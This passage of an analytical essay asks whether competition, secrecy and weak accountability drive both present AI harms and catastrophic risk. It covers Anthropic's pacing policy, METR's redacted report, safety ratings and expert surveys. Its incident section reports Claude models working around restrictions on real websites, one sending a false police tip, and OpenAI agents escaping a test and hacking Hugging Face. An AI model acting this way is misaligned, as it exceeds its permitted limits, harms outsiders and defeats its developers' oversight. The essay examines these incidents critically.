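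These numbers are invented, and the reasoning applies only to misuse. If two carelessly built systems each had an independent 5% chance of escaping human control, the second would raise the chance of at least one escape from 5% to 9.75%. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much worse excuse for weakening precautions against loss of control than for weakening precautions against misuse. The companies have also only reserved the right to act under these clauses, and the clauses are not evidence that any company has done so.

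In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In February 2026, TIME reported that the company had dropped this pledge. The new policy committed Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

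Anthropic cited its competitors as one reason for removing a precaution. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors continued. The company had other reasons, including the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a danger threshold, but its statement is still unusually direct evidence of race dynamics.

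*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a commitment in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter says OpenAI fears a late race that leaves too little time for precautions. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify.

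### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI that automates AI research. They warned that this automation might make capabilities advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, so some of the people who reported this pressure also help decide how fast their companies develop AI.

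Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a game where each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both stopped. It lists obstacles to a slowdown, including the fear that China would take the lead if only US companies slowed down, and the dependence of roughly 40% of the stock market on hopes for AI.

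Mutual restraint may still be possible, because under some conditions in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back as well. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the statement, saying that it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

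Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about who should govern frontier AI development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and promised to help build the systems a credible pause would need. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone".

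In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sorted possible measures by how many parties would have to take part. Anthropic would take the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third would need agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Coordination would let developers take that time without giving up their commercial advantage.

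Competition law may prevent frontier AI companies from agreeing to pause, even if the pause would protect third parties from catastrophe. US antitrust law restricts deals in which competitors limit what they produce, because such deals usually harm customers, and a joint pause could look like one. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), Felstead warned that the law might block the coordinated pause Anthropic had raised. He had argued in a 2025 paper that fear of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if the fear is unfounded.

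The companies' statements also serve their own interests, because an executive who says that nobody can slow down alone is excusing the company's own speed and asking for rules that would bind its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic's policy change is stronger evidence of competitive pressure than these statements, because the company acted on the pressure.

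### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic unilaterally delayed the main stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the alignment of its models. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

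*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also held back the general release of some new models because its tools for detecting misuse were not good enough. It had limited its own employees' use of another frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It planned to try waiting two weeks before letting a new frontier model help train later ones. Amodei said the company could extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

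A racing company can therefore slow down alone, at least briefly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Many things move a share price in a day, but Trout's worry that a developer that falls behind could lose its investors did not immediately come true here.

Anthropic was unusually well placed to wait. Eleven days earlier it had raised $81 billion by selling shares, and in September Karpf had described it as the company in the lead. In Armstrong's model, a leader takes more care when its advantage is larger. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had promised a delay only if the company was ahead. The episode is weak evidence of what a company in second place would do, and six weeks is a short time for work that may need years. Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because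 authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Amodei also argues that competition can strengthen precautions, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He writes that other companies become much more interested in that practice after a few recruits have done this. Such recruiting pressure could address dangers that customers do not notice, because AI researchers are better able to judge a company's precautions and may care about harm to outsiders. However, the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. He concedes that a company influences others' precautions more when it leads the field, and that leading also accelerates the field.

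Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Mowshowitz considers even the best of those practices inadequate, so they don't seem to justify the race. They could justify it if they were good enough to control the systems. The disagreement is partly about how hard the technical problem is, and evidence that competitors copy one another's safety measures cannot settle that.

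### The evidence METR could not publish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI had sped up the company's research. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

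METR looked at scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and compared their recent growth with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
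| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its old scores suggested, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

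Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind the overall judgement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

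In this case, racing between developers led to secrecy. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its lead, to avoid speeding up the whole industry, or both, and each motive depends on there being other developers. A developer with no competitors could still hide evidence to avoid embarrassment or to keep it from criminals. Secrecy also has causes other than competition, since officials in the Dutch childcare case withheld reasons and files although they had no competitors.

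Secrecy of this kind also weakens accountability. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the deletions and requested the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), calling the material highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that the deletions make METR's work hard to verify and described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

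Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that this reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's explanation doesn't fully answer that request. The danger of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it justifies withholding it from a confidential reader only if that reader might leak it.

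The agreement with METR still made Anthropic less opaque. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to delete material, and whether METR's own findings depended on the deleted material. It could also publicly disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

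The disagreement was partly about how much the public had learned. Anthropic's public report in August called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to a doubling. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed.

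In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found a more basic problem, which was that Anthropic's February report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants and imprecise questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report drew substantially on evidence the public could not see. An outside reader with access to private evidence can expose a weak safety argument, but the public then has to trust that reader's judgement.

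### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Small incidents can also show whether precautions work. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

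In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip was a small present harm to the police and the people in the case, who had not chosen to take part in Anthropic's work. A false report can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, but the spam label probably prevented most of the damage here.

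The Philadelphia case is also evidence about loss of control, which would become a catastrophe only if a system acted outside its developer's limits, the developer missed it or could not stop it, and the damage became enormous. In Philadelphia, the system acted outside Anthropic's limits, and Anthropic did not notice for weeks. The action was harmless only because it was small in scale. A more capable model that went unnoticed for as long could do far more, whether or not it had any aim beyond completing its task.

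This does not show that a catastrophe is likely. A company may watch its most powerful models more closely than a small one such as Haiku, and submitting a web form is much easier than evading a serious attempt at shutdown. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which removes an opportunity for such actions but does not correct the tendency to work around restrictions.

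A more serious incident happened at OpenAI the same month. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described it in a letter to the UK's AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

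Amodei wrote in September that the incident had injured no one and done little economic damage, but that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at his own company. His forecast assumes that the agents' capabilities will grow faster than both their alignment and the defences of the systems they attack.

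In these two incidents, the clearest link between present harm and catastrophic risk is a technical fault that monitoring failed to contain. The published accounts contain no evidence that a rival's deadline led either company to run its tests this way. Competition might have reduced the time for building better containment, but showing this would require evidence about how the companies planned the tests, and they have not published any.

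### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can warn of a problem before outsiders know about it. The 2024 letter on the right to warn argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the issue again.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

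The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from the public record who is right. To judge the firings, they would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI treats other breaches as severely. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. A company could also use a real breach as an excuse to remove a critic.

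The dismissals could weaken a precaution even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, and whatever its motive. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator may decide not to contact one at all. The researchers have expressed this fear, but so far no one has measured the effect. A clear rule about what staff may tell an approved evaluator would reduce the uncertainty without allowing them to publish trade secrets.

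At Anthropic, by contrast, METR worked with agreed access and limits on publication. The limits were severe, but the arrangement gave employees an authorised way to speak to an outsider. According to Johnson, Anthropic reported in November that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture all had evaluators inside the company.

### What the White House Accord and the European Union can compel

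The White House Accord is voluntary, so it cannot compel its six signatories to accept the audits it calls for. A company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no penalty under the accord. In Gan's model, the accord also leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

Voluntary testing has the same weakness, because a company can value its partnership with a tester and still decide for each model whether to give the tester access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI safety institute. In a December letter, White nevertheless praised the company's work with the institute.

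Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block the training or release of dangerous models. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that such rules should add to existing liability law rather than replace it, and that following them should not protect a company from being sued. His own company, Anthropic, would then be exposed to both regulation and lawsuits.

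Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore pay up to €1.5 billion, far less than the cost of the $20 billion accident that Trout considers. Losing access to the European market could cost it much more, and the Commission can act before an accident happens.

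The law may not cover testing, the stage at which many precautions fail. By mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web, but some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could act against a dangerous model on sale in Europe but not against a careless experiment in California, even if the agents involved broke into other companies' computers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. The investigations could help it establish whether the exemption still applies when a test has effects outside the laboratory.

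## Company ratings and expert surveys

Case records cover only organisations that somebody had a reason to investigate. Researchers who rate companies ask the same questions about every major developer, including those that have avoided scandal. If competition, secrecy or weak accountability drives both present harms and catastrophic risk, the ratings should show that companies that handle present harms badly also take poor precautions against catastrophe. Expert surveys show how specialists compare the risks, but they can't test causes in this way.

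### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for many products. Since October 2023, Stanford University researchers have scored the developers of these models out of 100 for what they disclose. One early question was whether a developer reveals the wages it pays data labelers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) covers 13 companies. Seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

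*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score was 37 in the index's first edition. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, with scores around 75, 35 and 15. Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use for training, and what happens once people use their models. They more often publish test results, though seldom in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

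The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change in company behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and raised the standard for some of them. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would be about 48. Some companies' scores still fell much further than the average. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18.

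### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, issues a broader rating twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts gave nine companies a letter grade in each of six domains, which together covered 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute supplied evidence gathered up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. It averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

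The table leaves out the sixth domain, governance and accountability. The "Current harms" column corresponds to present harms. The next three columns, which mostly concern catastrophic risk, cover a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, its rules for responding to them, and its plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
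|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | D− | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Since the previous edition, in December 2025, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen and only Meta's has risen. Existential safety was already the weakest domain. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that every company received a D or an F for it in December. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers.

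### Comparing the grades company by company

At first sight, the grades support the idea of a shared cause. On the index's scale, where a B is 3, a C is 2 and an F is 0, the top three companies average 2.2 for current harms and 2.3 for safety frameworks. The other six average 0.8 and 0.7. No company has a good grade in one domain and a failing grade in the other.

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly together). These are the correlations between the grade for current harms and each of the three grades for catastrophic risk:

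| Current harms compared with | All nine companies | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.60 | −0.33 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Existential safety | 0.75 | No result, because all six have an F |

The relation comes almost entirely from the gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the other six companies. Among those six, a company's grade for current harms is a poor guide to its precautions against catastrophe. Meta has a D− for current harms but a C− for its safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba each have a C− for current harms and an F for both risk assessment and existential safety.

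Nine companies are too few to prove much. Even if they were a random, independent sample, a correlation of 0.70 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. But they are not independent, because they hire from the same pool of researchers and copy one another's policies.

A real correlation would not show which of the three drivers, if any, produced it. The top three companies may have more money and staff for every kind of safety work. They may also take more care because they are ahead, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when its advantage is large. The index does not measure how much competitive pressure each company faces. All nine face some, but pressure that affected them equally could not explain why their grades differ.

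The Chinese companies' ratings provide a rough test of whether accountability improves safety. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. It describes their reliance on government guidance for existential safety as "complete passivity". Outside rules may therefore have improved their handling of present harms without leading them to prepare for catastrophe. But DeepSeek works under the same government and has a D− for current harms, so regulation can't be the whole explanation. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws. However, the index stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models, so Mistral's grades can't be used to judge the effect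 of those fines.

### Whether the ratings measure disclosure or conduct

Companies' grades for information sharing correlate strongly with their grades for current harms (0.79) and safety frameworks (0.93). Adjusting for information sharing removes the positive correlation between current harms and safety frameworks, leaving a slightly negative one (−0.17). Nine companies are too few for a precise adjustment, but the result suggests that openness accounts for much of the original correlation.

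Secretive companies may take less care over both present harms and catastrophic risk, which would make secrecy look like a shared cause. But reviewers can credit only what they can see, so a secretive company would get low grades in every domain even if its private precautions were excellent. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The other four, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all have an overall grade of D− or F.

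The same seven people also graded every domain, so a reviewer who thought well of a company's research might have graded its products generously. Several of them have strong views on AI catastrophe, including David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. These views may have made the grades for existential safety harsher, but they would not by themselves explain why one company does better than another.

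Stanford's transparency scores come from a different team, which avoids the problem of shared reviewers. The team covered five of the six companies ranked below the top three, giving DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. The two least transparent, Mistral and xAI, are also the two with an F for current harms. Grades for safety frameworks don't follow this pattern, since DeepSeek, the most transparent of the five, has an F and xAI, the least transparent, has a D. Within this small group, transparency goes with better handling of present harms but not with better rules for catastrophic ones. The transparency scores concern models from 2025, such as Grok 3 and Llama 4, whereas the Safety Index covers evidence up to June 2026.

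What a company discloses can differ widely from what it does. IBM is the only company that describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, which helps them look for bias but does not make the model safe. DeepSeek and Alibaba score poorly on transparency even though anyone can download their models' weights. An index of what companies publish also does not cover rules they keep private, such as the ones Meta wrote for its chatbots.

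The Safety Index partly considers companies' conduct. For example, its reviewers found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but the institute says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, which has the best grade for current harms, for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. A domain grade combines such criticism with eight other indicators and can't show how many people a company's products have hurt.

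These ratings therefore provide weak support for the claim that present harms and catastrophic risk share a cause. Three companies scored better than the rest on both, and disclosure appears to explain much of the difference. A stronger test would use evidence that does not depend on disclosure, such as inspections with equal access to every company, and compare the results with measured injuries and how close each company's rivals were.

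### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares risks instead of companies. It surveyed 272 participants from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. Participants could revise their answers after each of the first two rounds. The researchers published the results in June 2026.

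The list of 24 risks came from an earlier review of 74 classifications. For most questions, participants rated only the risks they said they knew well, so different groups judged different risks. A hundred participants claimed expertise in unfair discrimination, 125 in misalignment and 68 in competitive dynamics.

For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who gave 50 points to level 3, 30 to level 4 and 20 to level 5 would be predicting an average severity of 3.7 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Participants did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

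| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Misalignment | Below the top five | About 17% | 9% |
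| Unfair discrimination | Below the top five | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |

The top five risks are almost tied on severity, so their exact order means little. The 16.6% estimate for competitive dynamics is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. With mitigations, the experts put discrimination, misalignment and competition between 5% and 10%. The figure for discrimination is surprising if catastrophe means mass death or loss of human control, because it is hard to see how biased decisions could cause either within five years.

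### A broad definition of catastrophe

The study defines catastrophe much more broadly. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused financial losses of at least $100 billion, or resulted in "systemic oppression at global scale" or a total surveillance state. Participants were told to use the highest level that applied, so a risk needed to reach the top level on only one of ten such scales, according to MIT FutureTech.

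A present harm can therefore become catastrophic by accumulating. Losses of $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years, without any deaths. One participant wrote that the cost of biased models would be "extremely difficult to keep under $20b annually" with only pragmatic measures. Another thought discrimination was more likely to stay at the middle levels, and gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm. The first comment shows how discrimination could reach the top level, though neither shows how a typical participant reasoned.

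The researchers acknowledge that the scales may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi study's numbers may also be higher because of who took part. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

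A separate question, which did not use the severity scales, asked all participants to choose the three risks that concerned them most. They disagreed widely, but weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, disinformation and influence, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities. The leading concerns include familiar political harms as well as potential catastrophes.

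### Competition as a risk and as a cause

The study listed competitive dynamics beside the other risks and did not ask whether competition causes them. If a company hurries a model to market with weak safeguards and a terrorist uses it to make a weapon, the deaths could count towards competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks. Participants rating competition had to decide how much of such harm to include, so subtracting its 16.6% from the other figures would not show what would remain without a race. The study's definition of competitive dynamics also assumes that racing makes releases less safe, so participants could not question that.

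Some participants suggested how competition might worsen discrimination. One expected competitive pressure to lead companies to evade measures such as bias audits. Another wrote that using more computing power to have a model review its answers can reduce bias, but makes the service less competitive on cost. Researchers could test the second mechanism by comparing how much checking companies do in markets with different numbers of rivals.

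Experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for the other risks with reported figures. The researchers caution that higher starting estimates have more room to fall, but this cannot explain why the estimate for competition fell further than those for weapons and cyberattacks, which started higher. The experts may think racing is comparatively easy to restrain, but the study did not specify the mitigations, so one participant might have imagined better audits and another an international treaty.

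The list does not include secrecy. The closest entry, "lack of transparency or interpretability", concerns the difficulty of explaining how AI systems reach their decisions, which could remain even if a company published everything it knew about a model.

To test for a common driver, a future survey could ask the same experts to estimate the harm from discrimination and from misalignment twice, once under today's competition and once with developers under an enforceable agreement to slow down. If both estimates were lower under the agreement, this would show that the experts believe removing competition would reduce both harms, but it would not be evidence that they are right.

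### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The study's findings on accountability bear more directly on a common driver. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable each of seven groups was to each risk, and then how responsible it was for addressing that risk. "Responsible" combined having a duty to act, being able to act, and contributing to the harm.

AI users, and people affected by AI they don't use, had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. The affected people scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility but 3 or 4 for vulnerability, because they risk lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage rather than direct harm. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored high for responsibility.

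The researchers call this gap a form of moral hazard, using the term more loosely than Trout. They argue that when a developer slows down to make its system safer, it bears the competitive disadvantage while society gets most of the benefit.

Such a gap exists in many industries. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, compares AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is also most exposed to failures that engineers, manufacturers and regulators must prevent. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible parties a reason to act. The gap drives harm only where these mechanisms are weak, and the team considers them new or missing for AI.

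The researchers also fear that companies and governments will fail together, because competition gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker regulation. Participants estimated similar chances of catastrophe from competitive dynamics and governance failure, between 14% and 17%.

The gap between exposure and responsibility appears across nearly all the risks, from discrimination to misalignment, which fits the idea that weak accountability contributes to both present harms and catastrophic risk. But the participants rated who *should* act, not how effectively anyone makes them act. The researchers proposed incentives as the explanation, and they say only that the ratings are consistent with it.

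### Machine-learning researchers on safety and bias

The Delphi participants work on AI risk, so their views may differ from those of the people who develop AI methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

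Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included work on biased decisions. Some may have cared less about bias than about other dangers. Others may have thought that bias already received enough attention, or that a broader field needed less additional work. The difference suggests that support for research on one kind of harm does not necessarily extend to the other, but it is not evidence about whether the harms have the same causes.

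## Whether shared causes settle what to work on first

Proponents of the common-cause reply argue that people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe need not compete. The inference has three steps:

1. Competition, secrecy or weak accountability contributes to both present harms and catastrophic risk.
2. Weakening that driver would therefore reduce both.
3. So nobody has to choose between working on one and working on the other.

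People can agree on the causes and still disagree about priorities, as the reaction to the 2023 pause letter showed. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the environmental costs and biases of large language models. The four objected to the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, where they said regulation should focus on "transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices". They also described the race towards ever larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Together, these remarks come close to naming competition, secrecy and weak accountability as causes. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals,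 but thought its hype about powerful digital minds overshadowed them.

Acting on a shared cause of present and catastrophic harms may not reduce both, because the cause operates in many places and a measure may reach only one of them. For example, a rule against loosening chatbot restrictions to attract teenage users would restrain the competition that Meta's employees described, but it would not change the race in capability research.

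### Unequal benefits from one reform

A measure that reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk may reduce one much more than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competition, secrecy and weak accountability account for 80% of present harms and 30% of catastrophic risk, and that halving these drivers would halve the harm and risk they account for. A reform that did this would cut present harms by 40% and catastrophic risk by 15%. Much of the remaining 60% of present harms and 85% of catastrophic risk would have other causes, which need separate work.

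Now suppose the same money could pay for research on controlling advanced AI, which would cut present harms by 5% and catastrophic risk by 25%.

| Use of the money (invented figures) | Cut in present harms | Cut in catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the drivers | 40% | 15% |
| Research on controlling advanced AI | 5% | 25% |

Choosing the research over the reform means giving up a 35-percentage-point reduction in present harms for a 10-point reduction in catastrophic risk. That is the better choice only for someone who thinks reducing catastrophic risk by a point matters at least 3.5 times as much as reducing present harms by a point. People who give catastrophic risk less weight than that can agree on the reform, but someone who gives it ten times the weight would fund the research first. Nobody has measured the real percentages, and they could also favour work on catastrophic risk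 over work on present harms.

Like money, lawmaking capacity and public attention are limited. Noema points out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that people tend to judge what deserves attention by what others pay attention to. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that talk of annihilation makes algorithmic bias look trivial. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeated the argument that such talk is a distraction, and named data centres and military AI as the neglected harms.

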